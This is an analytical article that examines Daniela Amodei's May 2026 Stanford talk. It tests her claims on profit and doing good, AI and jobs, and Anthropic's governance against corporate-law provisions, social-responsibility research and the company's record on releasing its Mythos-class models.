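# Daniela Amodei's May 2026 talk at Stanford on AI and responsibility: what she claimed and what the evidence shows

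## The talk and its claims

On May 7, 2026, Daniela Amodei, president and co-founder of the artificial intelligence (AI) company Anthropic, gave an interview before students at Stanford Graduate School of Business. She argued that a company can make money and do good at the same time, that AI has so far mostly helped people at work and seldom replaced them, and that people in poorer countries are more hopeful about AI than people in richer ones. Much of this can be checked against surveys, company records and experiments. Amodei has a large stake in the answers, and most of the data she mentioned came from Anthropic.

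The interview was part of View From The Top, the dean's speaker series, which began in 1978 and in which students interview visiting leaders on stage. Gintare Zukauskaite, an MBA student in the Class of 2026, interviewed Amodei before a full room. When she asked who used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, so many hands went up that Amodei joked the students would do the same for Sam Altman and ChatGPT, his company OpenAI's rival product. The exchange was friendly. Zukauskaite mostly moved from one question to the next without challenging the answers, and afterwards she praised Amodei's humility and openness.

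Two accounts of the event matter most. The first is The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026), which the student newspaper published online early on May 8. The second is the full transcript that Stanford published on June 29 with an introduction by McDowell (2026), a producer at the business school. Software generated the transcript and staff lightly edited it, and Stanford warns that it may contain errors or omissions. In one clear error, Amodei calls AI "complimentary" rather than "complementary" to human skills. The Stanford transcript is still the better record, since The Transcript Desk's *Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*, a separate and heavily reworded transcript of the video, supports it on the main points where it differs from the newspaper.

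### Amodei and Anthropic

Amodei came to AI from outside computing. She took a degree in English literature, politics and music at the University of California, Santa Cruz, according to Stanford's *Daniela Amodei @ Entrepreneurial Thought Leader Speaker Series (ETL)* (2024), the notice for an earlier talk. The dates that follow come from Cox (2026), *Dispatch from Anthropic*. Amodei graduated in 2009 and worked in international development and global health, then on a congressional campaign and on Capitol Hill. In 2013 she joined the payments company Stripe, which by her account had about 40 people at the time. She worked there first as a recruiter and then in risk management. She moved to OpenAI in 2018 and rose to vice president of safety and policy. At Stanford she called herself a generalist and imagined a reader of her CV asking, "What is this lady actually good at?"

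Daniela Amodei, her brother Dario and five colleagues left OpenAI in December 2020, the date Zukauskaite gave on stage, and founded Anthropic in 2021. The Stanford Daily dates their departure to 2021. Dario Amodei is chief executive. The company makes Claude, which people use through chat apps and coding tools and businesses build into their own software. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public benefit alongside the shareholders' interests. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for the lasting good of humanity, and lists Daniela Amodei as president and chairperson of the board.

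Anthropic's shares did not trade publicly until November 19, 2026, months after the talk, when the largest public offering in history raised more than $81 billion. In *After Anthropic's IPO, Daniela Amodei is now the world's 15th richest woman*, Hinchliffe (2026) puts her fortune at $24 billion and says she handles safety, trust, and much of the commercial strategy and daily management. She is therefore responsible for both safety and sales, and the students asked her about the balance between them.

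### The interview

Asked why the founders had left OpenAI, Amodei said they had been "running towards something". They wanted a company that put safety and responsibility first, and building one seemed easier than doing that at OpenAI. Choosing the legal form took a while, because they expected AI to create a great deal of economic value and meant to be a commercial business. She did not name any OpenAI decision that had led them to leave. Her brother was similarly general in an interview that Singju Post transcribed. He advised against arguing with someone else's vision and said that people with a different one should leave and be responsible for their own mistakes.

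Amodei said the founding team had unusual advantages. She and Dario had managed their five co-founders at OpenAI, and she had known two of them for about 15 years. She recommended that students choosing business partners take a holiday with them as a trial.

Zukauskaite then asked what "AI safety" means. Amodei admitted that the term had become a catchall and defined it as "radical responsibility" for the technology one builds. As a warning, she said that social media's developers never set out to give teenage girls eating disorders, but optimised for growth without thinking through the other effects. AI companies come later and can try to foresee the harm. Her definition included preventing chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, as well as child safety, users' wellbeing, misinformation and election integrity. It makes safety a matter of how a developer behaves, so a model's test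 score can be only part of the evidence for it.

Amodei said that safety and the need for revenue conflict less than people expect, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which dislike risk and don't want a model that makes more things up. She said safety and commercial interest had been "100% in alignment" until recently.

That argument covers only part of her definition of safety. Buyers will pay to avoid invented facts and harmful answers because those faults hurt them. But a model that helps someone make a pathogen or spread lies about an election hurts people who never bought it, and customers' dislike of errors gives a company much less reason to prevent that.

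Amodei did go on to describe a conflict. She said models now improve so fast that "the tension is about time". A company may have something its customers want before it understands the risks. Her example was the Mythos-class model, a type of Claude that Anthropic was then withholding from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. She said that refusing other customers was uncomfortable, but that releasing the model before the flaws were patched would be irresponsible. To justify the delay, she appealed to the company's mission and no longer to its customers' wishes.

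Zukauskaite raised a harder problem in conversation with McDowell after the event, which is that competitors may not put safety ahead of speed, and a company that does cannot make the others follow. Nobody asked Amodei about this on stage. Four months later, in remarks that appear in PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), her brother argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used that time to work on alignment, which means getting models to pursue the aims their makers intend.

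Amodei's answer on jobs was more careful than short versions of it suggest. She said the question was very complicated, that AI has created some jobs and will end others, and that nobody knows what form the coming changes will take. For AI's current effects, she relied on the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's series of reports that classify samples of Claude use by work task and manner of use. She said the index mostly shows AI enabling work and replacing it in a "vanishingly small number of cases", chiefly in customer service. The Stanford Daily reported that the index mostly shows AI enabling work but left out the exception.

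The index is a natural source on how people work with Claude, but it is weak evidence about whether they keep their jobs. Someone whose employer cuts their job stops bringing tasks to Claude and drops out of the sample.

Amodei said business leaders ask her whether a daughter at Stanford should still major in computer science. She guessed that software developers will still exist but will write less code and spend more of their time with product managers and customers.

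Amodei said that preparing people, and not merely making them anxious, starts with research and openness about its results, even when critics hear only negativity. She also wanted experiments with how work, meaning and social life fit together. She thought the rest was beyond any technology company, because job loss will become a political issue that governments, universities and civil society need to discuss. She returned to this at the November share listing, where, as Hinchliffe reported, she told people uneasy about AI that the technology needed "not your trust, not your use, but your voice".

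Speaking about people outside Silicon Valley, Amodei said that AI users are generally, though not only, college-educated, that more of them are men than women, that race and wealth play a part, and that use is unequal around the world. The Stanford Daily reported this as a skew towards "college-educated men in higher-income countries", which combines the separate tendencies she listed into a single group. Each tendency could hold without that group making up most users. She also said that most of the world's developers do not yet use coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

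She also said that people in developing countries are much more optimistic about AI and see it as a possible equaliser, "almost universally" so across the Global South. People in the United States, Europe and parts of Asia, she said, worry more about losing what they have. "What do we do with this information? I have no idea," she added. She attributed the finding to data that Anthropic had collected but did not name the study.

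Of her worries, Amodei spent the most time on over-reliance. She cited what she believed to be the largest qualitative study ever done, in which Claude interviewed roughly 81,000 people about AI. Some felt newly capable, as she did when Claude built her a website that would have taken her a year. Others said they could have thought something through but found it easier to let the AI do it, a feeling she had no word for. She admitted that she does this too, and that she trusts answers blindly even though Claude is sometimes wrong.

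Amodei said that people have an inherent desire to learn and that AI used incorrectly "can sort of disable that". In The Stanford Daily's version of that sentence, AI "has a cognitive effect", a phrase that isn't in Stanford's transcript. The newspaper's wording sounds like a finding about the brain, but in the transcript she is talking about curiosity and effort.

Her remedy was better product design. She described Claude's learning mode, which is meant to guide students towards an answer instead of supplying it, as a patient tutor that helps them get unstuck. Her contrasting example was a student who pastes homework into ChatGPT and copies out the result. She offered no evidence that students learn more in learning mode, or that they choose it when a quicker option is available.

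Amodei expects people to prize interpersonal skills as AI takes over more of the tasks of analysts, developers and copy editors. She gave the example of medicine, where she said AI will become very good at diagnosis, so a doctor's bedside manner will be "five times more important". She cited medical literature, without naming any of it, in which patients who like their doctors have better outcomes. She guessed that these doctors try harder and order the unexpected test. If she is right, part of the benefit comes from better diagnosis, which she expects AI to provide.

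Her own favourite uses of Claude are more modest. She uploads several years of performance reviews and asks it to find patterns in how her staff have developed, and she has it read their feedback on her. She has two small children, and she ranked its help with potty training above everything else it had done.

Zukauskaite ended by asking for one piece of advice, and Amodei gave two. The first was that founders should work on something they care about, because that carries them through the bad periods. The second, which the newspaper used to open its report, was that "being in business doesn't have to be in tension with doing good". She called this idea very new and praised a generation of founders who hold it. She then made a stronger claim, that "the desire to do good is a strong correlate with actually doing well".

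The two claims need different evidence. One profitable, well-behaved company would be enough to show that business and doing good can go together. Showing that they are correlated requires evidence about companies in general, including well-intentioned ones that failed, whose founders are seldom invited to speak at Stanford. Amodei supported the correlation with her impression of the founders she had come across.

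### Questions from the audience

A second-year MBA student asked about an AI bubble, distinguishing between company valuations, infrastructure spending and the pace of technical progress. Amodei addressed the spending, saying that companies must buy compute, the processing power used to train and run models, far in advance and while it is scarce. She said Anthropic and OpenAI are making "a calculated bet" that revenue will cover the cost. She was confident in that bet, given how fast both companies' revenue had grown, but said that there would be a problem if the growth ever changed, and that the industry "could absolutely be wrong".

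The stakes have become clearer since the talk. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported from Anthropic's filing that the company had compute commitments of $895.4 billion, against revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Another student asked about the right balance between regulation and innovation. Amodei said that sensible regulation is necessary and that the previous generation of technology would have benefited from slightly more of it, but that companies also need room to try things. She most feared a partisan quarrel between people who treat all regulation as bad and people who treat all innovation as bad. She hoped companies and regulators would cooperate, since companies see every day how people abuse their models and regulators know how to write workable, enforceable rules. She said that some regulation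 makes little sense and some is critical, but gave no example of either, so her answer fits almost any position short of the extremes. Dario Amodei was more direct a month later. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he called for government intervention to reduce risks to the public.

The last question was what individuals should do to protect sensitive data such as their health records. Amodei said companies have a duty to protect it and the public should hold them to that. She said conversations with an AI are more personal than anything people post on social media, which is partly why Anthropic keeps advertisements out of Claude. She had no perfect answer about what individuals can do, and turned to whether medical advice from an AI is reliable. She said medical questions are among the most common casual uses of Claude, and that in her experience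 Claude had been right about complex cases more often than her doctors. Even so, she would never act on its advice without checking with a licensed professional, since models make things up and cannot examine a patient. She suggested treating Claude like a friend who is a good doctor but not a specialist.

### The claims that evidence can test

All the identifiable data Amodei referred to came from Anthropic: the Economic Index, the 81,000 interviews and the unnamed source on attitudes in developing countries. She otherwise relied on experience, reasoning about incentives and general references to usage figures. Her main testable claims are below, with the limits she put on them.

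| Claim | Evidence she offered | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Business and doing good need not conflict, and the desire to do good correlates with success | Her impression of recent founders | Theory, and studies that follow the conduct and results of many firms |
| Safety is good for sales; the tension is now about time | Business customers dislike risk; the withheld model | Anthropic's decisions in cases where safety would cost it revenue or time |
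| AI so far mostly complements workers, with customer service the main exception; nobody knows how jobs will change | The Economic Index | Records of use for how people work with AI; employment data and employers' reports for jobs |
| Software developers will remain but write less code | Her own guess | Hiring and employment of developers over several years |
| AI users are more often graduates and men, and use is uneven by wealth, race and country | General reference to usage figures | Representative surveys, and records of use by country |
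| People in developing countries are much more optimistic about AI | Unnamed data collected by Anthropic | Surveys that put the same question to representative samples in many countries |
| Careless use of AI can disable the desire to learn, while tutoring by AI can make people smarter | The 81,000 interviews, her own habits and a description of learning mode | Experiments that measure what people can do afterwards without AI |
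| Claude can help with medical questions, if a professional checks the answer | Her experience with her own doctors | Trials in which patients or doctors use AI on cases with known answers |
| The industry's spending on compute should pay off, but is a bet that could fail | Fast growth in revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI | Company accounts that set revenue against commitments over several years |

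## Can a company do well by doing good? Theory, law and studies of many firms

In her closing advice to the Stanford students, Amodei combined three claims: that a company can make money and do good at the same time, that wanting to do good is associated with success, and that people have only recently begun to think so.

In McDowell's transcript, Amodei dates this change in thinking to "the past five to 10 years" and contrasts it with a feeling that only "mean, sucky people" can build a business.

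### An idea with a long history

Robert Owen began managing the cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland in 1800. He shortened the working day, stopped employing children under ten and opened a school. The mills made money, but his partners wanted more profit and objected to the expense. In 1813 he bought them out with the help of new investors, including the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. The new investors agreed to take no more than 5% a year on their capital.

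Later industrialists repeated the experiment. The Cadbury brothers, Quaker chocolate makers, moved their factory out of central Birmingham in 1879, and George Cadbury later built a village of houses with gardens beside it. In 1914 Henry Ford raised pay to $5 a day for many of his workers, roughly double the usual rate, and far fewer of them quit. When Ford then tried to hold back special dividends, saying he wanted to employ more people and sell cheaper cars, two shareholders, the Dodge brothers, sued him. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit and ordered Ford's company to pay a special dividend.

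In 1932 the law professors Adolf Berle and Merrick Dodd debated in the *Harvard Law Review* whether managers should serve only shareholders, and in 1953 the economist Howard Bowen published *Social Responsibilities of the Businessman*. Michael Porter and Mark Kramer made the argument closest to Amodei's in *Creating Shared Value* (2011). They urged companies to look for profit in meeting social needs and to stop treating good works as a side expense. In 2014, before Anthropic was founded, Andrew Crane and colleagues replied that the idea was unoriginal and that Porter and Kramer had overlooked cases in which social and economic goals conflict.

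Lawmakers had also acted by then. Maryland passed the first statute for benefit corporations in 2010, and Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013) dates Delaware's version, the legal form that Anthropic uses, to August 1, 2013. That is almost 13 years before the talk, further back than either of the time spans Amodei gave. A benefit corporation is different from a "B Corp", which is a private label that B Lab, a nonprofit founded in 2006, gives to companies that pass its social and environmental assessment.

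The evidence better supports her narrower claim that there is "more appetite" for the idea today. The sums involved have certainly changed. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) described Anthropic as set to become the most valuable company with public benefit status. That status evidently did not deter investors who put up tens of billions of dollars.

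### How Amodei's argument grew

In February 2024 Amodei spoke at Stanford with Emily Ma, an adjunct lecturer. Stanford eCorner's *‘Helpful, Honest, Harmless’ AI* (2024) presents the talk as an account of how the founders built values and ethical guardrails into their tools "from day one", and what other AI companies might learn from that. On this description, responsibility is a choice that founders make and others may copy, whether or not it is profitable.

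Her brother was making a more economic case at around the same time. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports his view that the way Anthropic competes can set off a "race to the top" on safety, in which rivals have to match it. Daniela Amodei also made a market argument in December 2025, when she said at a WIRED event in San Francisco that the market would reward safe AI. She compared Anthropic's habit of publishing Claude's weaknesses to a carmaker releasing its crash tests. A buyer who sees the alarming footage and learns that the maker then fixed the fault may be more inclined to buy, but the pedestrians the car could hit have no part in the sale.

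Some commercial evidence supported this. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* reported that the focus on safety was helping the company win big business customers. Sixth Street's *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*, an interview from January 2026, put the number of Anthropic's business customers at more than 300,000. Neither the report nor the figure separates the appeal of safety from that of Claude's other qualities, such as how well it writes code.

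Dario Amodei described the same policy as a burden. In February 2026 he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was under great commercial pressure and that, with its safety work, "we make it even harder for ourselves" (Fortune, 2026). The siblings can both be right, because a safety programme may win some customers and still cost more than it brings in.

### Friedman, Karnani and the customer who wants safe AI

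Milton Friedman made the best-known objection to corporate good works in *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*, published in *The New York Times Magazine* in 1970. He argued that managers work for the owners, so when they pursue a social goal beyond what law, ordinary ethics and profit call for, they spend money that belongs to shareholders, customers or staff. In effect, they levy a tax and decide how to spend it, though nobody elected them. Friedman did not object to good works that raise profits. For example, a company that employs half a small town may attract better workers by improving the town. But he thought it dishonest to call such spending social responsibility.

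By that standard, training Claude to invent fewer facts is ordinary product improvement. Friedman's objection applies when Anthropic withholds a model that its customers want, for the sake of people who are not its customers.

Anthropic has a reasonable answer. Its founders wrote the public purpose into the charter, which investors could read before buying shares. Friedman himself accepted that people may set up a corporation for a charitable purpose, such as a hospital, and that its managers will then aim at something other than profit. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), by Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, adds that Friedman's division of labour, in which companies earn the money and shareholders give it away, works only if a donation can undo the harm done in earning it. A shareholder cannot reverse a cyberattack by donating a dividend, so one who cares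 about such attacks may sensibly want the company to prevent them.

People who think that responsibility pays point to its effect on customers and staff. Stephanie Tully and Russell Winer (2014) pooled more than 80 papers on what consumers would pay for socially responsible products. On average, 60% of respondents said they would pay extra, and the mean premium was about 17%. Much of this research relied on what people said they would do, which they may not act on. For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a firm and hired workers. Advertising the work as socially oriented drew 25% more applicants, about the same increase as a 36% wage rise would have produced, and the people it attracted were more productive. Anthropic competes for a small number of very skilled researchers, so its reputation may be worth more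 to it in recruitment than in sales.

Aneel Karnani, a business professor at the University of Michigan, raised a different objection in *The Case Against Corporate Social Responsibility* (2010). He argued that companies will serve the public interest anyway when doing so is profitable, so appeals to their responsibility add nothing. When profit and the public interest conflict, he said, such appeals nearly always fail because managers who sacrifice profit must answer to shareholders who want it. He favored government regulation as the main remedy in those cases.

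Amodei's argument about business customers fits the half of Karnani's scheme where no appeal is needed. If buyers insist on reliable models, even a company with no interest in humanity's future will build them. Some of Anthropic's own language fits the other half. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the company's share prospectus, concludes that Anthropic will admit embedded outside evaluators on its own but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does.

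Karnani's scheme is too simple, though, because it assumes that managers already know which safety measures will be profitable and that shareholders can punish a manager who gives up profit. Managers often do not know, and a company that looks hard for dangers will find cheap fixes that a company watching only its sales would miss. Founders who control the votes can also give up profit for as long as the money lasts.

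### A worked example

To illustrate the problem with outsiders, suppose an AI company can make either of two improvements, each costing it $40,000 per business customer per year (an invented figure). One reduces false statements in the model's answers. The other stops strangers from using the model to attack hospitals' computers.

| Per customer, per year | Fewer false statements | Safeguard against attacks |
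|---|---|---|
| Cost to the AI company | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Loss the customer avoids | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Loss outsiders avoid | $0 | $300,000 |
| Most the customer will pay for it | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Best possible change in the company's profit | +$60,000 | −$35,000 |
| Gain to everyone together | +$60,000 | +$265,000 |

The safeguard does more than four times as much good, yet the company loses money on it. Economists call a harm that falls on people outside a sale an externality, a word Amodei used when she spoke about social media. Even a customer who cares about others might refuse to pay the full price of the safeguard, because almost all of the benefit would go to other people and competitors would pay nothing. If the safeguard sometimes blocked honest requests, the customer might pay to have it removed.

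If courts made the AI company pay for a fifth of the harm to outsiders, the safeguard would save it $60,000 in damages and earn $5,000 from the customer, leaving it $25,000 ahead. A scandal can have the same effect as a lawsuit if the public can trace the harm to the model. Amodei's case is therefore stronger for a failure that reporters can trace to one company, such as a chatbot giving a child dangerous advice, than for a propaganda campaign whose creators could have used any of several models.

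### What the law asks of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic's legal form, the public benefit corporation, is one attempt to fill the gap the market leaves. Section 362 of Delaware's corporation law, in Justia's *2021 Delaware Code* (2021), requires such a company to be run "in a manner that balances" the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter.

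Anthropic has described this duty in two ways. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an explanation on its website, says the law "expressly permits" directors to balance these interests. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, says the company is "required to balance" them. The prospectus is closer to the wording of the statute, but the website is closer to how the duty works in practice, because the law gives directors wide discretion. Directors meet the duty if they are informed, have no personal conflict of interest and reach a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. They owe no duty under these provisions to the people affected or to anyone who hopes to share in the public benefit.

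The Delaware Code also limits the consequences for directors who get the balance wrong. Unless they have a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise, their failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules on directors' personal liability and on the company's power to cover their legal costs. Owning the company's shares does not by itself create a conflict unless it would do so in an ordinary corporation. The rule on share ownership is relevant here because the president's shares are worth billions.

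Only stockholders can sue over the balance. Under section 367, in Justia's *2023 Delaware Code* (2023), they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, either 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Open Casebook notes that Delaware sets no such minimum for stockholders who sue on behalf of an ordinary corporation.

The November listing greatly lowered this barrier. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth $965 billion in its May funding round, so a plaintiff then needed a stake of around $19 billion. At the November 20 closing price of $88.91, reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a plaintiff needs only about 22,500 shares, worth about $2 million, which a pension fund or a moderately rich activist could afford.

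Critics of the form can accept all this and still call the duty weak. The people with the most to lose from a dangerous model can't sue to enforce it, and most of the stockholders who can bought their shares to make money. The company must report to its stockholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but the statute doesn't require it to publish the report or have an outside body check it. And since the duty also covers stockholders' financial interests, a stockholder could use it to complain that directors cared too much about humanity and too little about earnings.

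Defenders reply that the form is mainly useful for protecting directors who want to do the right thing. Ford lost in 1919 because he told the court that he was running his company partly for the public. Directors of a public benefit corporation who delay a profitable model can lawfully give the same reason. This protection is useful only if the directors want the delay, so much depends on who picks them.

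### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. The Trust is a separate body whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. It elects directors through a single Class T share, which has no economic value. Zinner reports that the Trust has had the right to elect all four since February 2026.

The Trust has five seats, four of which were filled in October. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the Trust; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms with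 no limit on renewal. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so their influence comes from choosing directors and giving advice.

The founders control almost everything else that comes to a vote. A company the seven of them own holds one Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote and so decides who fills the other three board seats. Public holders of Class A shares divide the remaining 49.9%, and the prospectus warns them that they will generally not affect any outcome "regardless of how they vote". Amazon and Google own Class N shares, which normally have no vote. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share follows the public's vote, and it lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who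 controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for a hostile buyer to replace the directors quickly.

Outside investors therefore have very little power to make Anthropic put profit first. It is much less clear whether the Trust could make the company put safety first against the wishes of the people who run it. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the listing, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything they disliked. On October 7, 2026, loops, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, complained in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing the Trust was still secret. Mowshowitz read the prospectus three weeks later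 and concluded that founders and employees, voting together, can overrule the Trust. He also thought the Trust's members looked like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body.

The Trust's independence also has weaknesses. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's highest court, left the Trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Trustees must give advance notice of new appointments to the board's nominating and governance committee, and Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Nasdaq's rules allow this because the Trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company". One of the Trust's board seats fell vacant in May and was still empty in early October, as loops noted. Although the Trust was entitled to choose a majority of the board, for more than four months it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and Dario Amodei, as chief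 executive, was entitled to break a tie.

In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), lawyers who helped to design the Trust defended stockholders' power to overrule it, on the grounds that trustees who answer to nobody could go wrong too. Overruling the trustees takes a large majority of stockholders, and the majority required grows over time as the technology becomes more powerful. The lawyers called the arrangement a "modest experiment", which seems fair, because it gives well-meaning founders and directors unusual freedom to act on their intentions but would do much less to restrain them if those intentions changed.

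### Do better-behaved companies earn more?

Amodei's strongest claim was that the desire to do good is "a strong correlate with actually doing well". Researchers have compared companies' social conduct with their financial results since the early 1970s, and several teams have pooled the findings in meta-analyses. Most of these report a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. By the usual convention, 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

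The most favourable of the well-known estimates comes from *Corporate Social and Financial Performance* (2003), in which Marc Orlitzky, Frank Schmidt and Sara Rynes combined 52 studies, with 388 correlations and 33,878 observations. The average correlation was 0.18, which rose to 0.36 after they corrected for sampling error and unreliable measures. The idea behind the correction is sound, because noisy measurements make a real relationship look weaker than it is. In its simplest form, the correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Doubling the correlation implies that this product was only about a quarter, so the higher figure can be right only if the measures were poor.

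Joshua Margolis, Hillary Elfenbein and James Walsh (2009) covered more research in *Does It Pay to Be Good... And Does It Matter?*, with 251 studies from 214 manuscripts. The mean correlation between companies' conduct and their financial performance was 0.13 and the median was 0.09. Both figures were lower in the 106 studies from the most recent decade covered. A correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in financial performance between companies. If both measures follow a normal distribution, a company with better-than-median conduct has a 54% chance of better-than-median results, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

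*ESG and Financial Performance* (2015), by Gunnar Friede, Timo Busch and Alexander Bassen, has the largest count. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, the headings under which investors grade companies' conduct. The paper draws on about 2,200 studies through 60 earlier reviews. People often cite its finding that roughly 90% of the studies showed a "nonnegative" relationship between ESG and financial performance, but that figure includes studies that found no relationship either way. Among the reviews that counted results, 48% of the studies were positive and 7% negative. Such counts give a tiny effect the same weight as a huge one. The average correlation in the meta-analyses was about 0.15.

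So the correlation is probably positive and fairly small, but its cause is less clear. Rich companies can afford good works. Sandra Waddock and Samuel Graves found in 1997 that strong financial results predicted later social performance, and that social performance also predicted later financial results. Margolis and colleagues found one of the closer links for charitable donations, which companies increase after a good year. Measuring conduct by reputation may also inflate the correlation, because people tend to think well of successful companies in every respect. Orlitzky and colleagues found higher correlations when researchers used this measure.

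It is similarly unclear whether founder control of the kind Anthropic has improves a company's results. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have gone public in the US since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders with secure control may make better decisions, but the founders of the most promising companies are also the ones who can get investors to accept such terms.

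Publication bias probably inflates the pooled figures, because authors and journals are less interested in studies that find no effect. Researchers can also choose among many measures. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six leading ESG raters in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022) and found that their scores correlated at only 0.54 on average. More than half of the divergence came from raters measuring the same quality in different ways. These disagreements can hide a real effect, and they also let a researcher who finds no effect with one rating try another.

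One well-known finding that looked especially helpful to Amodei's case was probably a statistical artefact, according to a later reanalysis. Mozaffar Khan, George Serafeim and Aaron Yoon (2016) reported that companies did better on the stock market if they scored well on the social issues that mattered to their own line of business, and gained nothing from scoring well on the rest. For an AI company, safety would surely be one of the issues that matter. The reanalysis, by Luca Berchicci and Andrew King (2022), tested the result under many other reasonable assumptions.

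Caroline Flammer came closer to isolating cause and effect in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?* (2015). She examined 2,729 shareholder proposals on social and environmental matters between 1997 and 2012, and focused on the close votes. A company where such a proposal wins 50.5% of the vote is probably much like one where it wins 49.5%, so which of them adopts the policy is nearly random. On the day of the vote, the share price of companies where the proposal narrowly passed rose by 0.92% relative to those where it narrowly failed. Such votes do not bind managers, who carried out about 52% of the proposals that passed. Flammer therefore divided 0.92 by 0.52 and estimated that adopting a proposal raised the company's value by 1.77%. Accounting profits also improved later.

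This is good evidence that some responsible policies increase profit, because a company's earlier wealth cannot explain whether a close vote passes. But it applies only to proposals that about half of the shareholders favoured, which are likely to be cheap or promising. The gains were also smaller at companies that already behaved well. Withholding one's best product for months is very different from anything in her sample.

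None of these studies measured what founders wanted, which was the subject of Amodei's claim. They recorded ratings, donations, policies and reputations, mostly at large listed companies that had survived long enough to have a record. The research gives her decent support for saying that a company can be responsible without doing badly financially. To show a *strong* correlation with founders' wishes, a study would have to record what a large group of founders wanted at the outset and then follow all of them, including those whose companies failed.

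## Anthropic's own record: decisions and accounts

Several times since 2021, Anthropic has had to choose between caution and revenue, or between keeping to a principle and keeping a customer. Amodei's account can be checked more closely against these choices than against an average over thousands of firms. She raised the best documented of these choices at Stanford, when she explained why the company was withholding its Mythos-class model.

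### From Project Glasswing to general release

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7, 2026, a month before the talk. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had found thousands of serious ones. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to groups that look after open-source software, which many commercial products depend on.

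Amodei told the students that release would be irresponsible until Anthropic was confident that "all of the patching that needs to be done has been done". In its April announcement, Anthropic had set a different condition. It did not plan to offer Mythos Preview to the public, but it wanted to offer other models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

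It did so on June 9, 33 days after the talk. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company released a public version less than three months after judging no existing safeguards sufficient. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's announcements, chiefly *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and from Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The counts come from Anthropic's public ledger of flaws Claude has found in open-source software.

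| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic starts Project Glasswing |
| May 7 | Amodei speaks at Stanford |
| May 22 | Anthropic has reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who have patched 97 |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer, to selected defenders |
| June 12 | The US government puts export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspends them for all users |
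| June 26 | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide, a day after the government lifts the controls |
| September 1 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 to everyone but keeps Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners |
| October 6 | Anthropic moves Glasswing's members into a larger programme for security professionals, with three levels of access |
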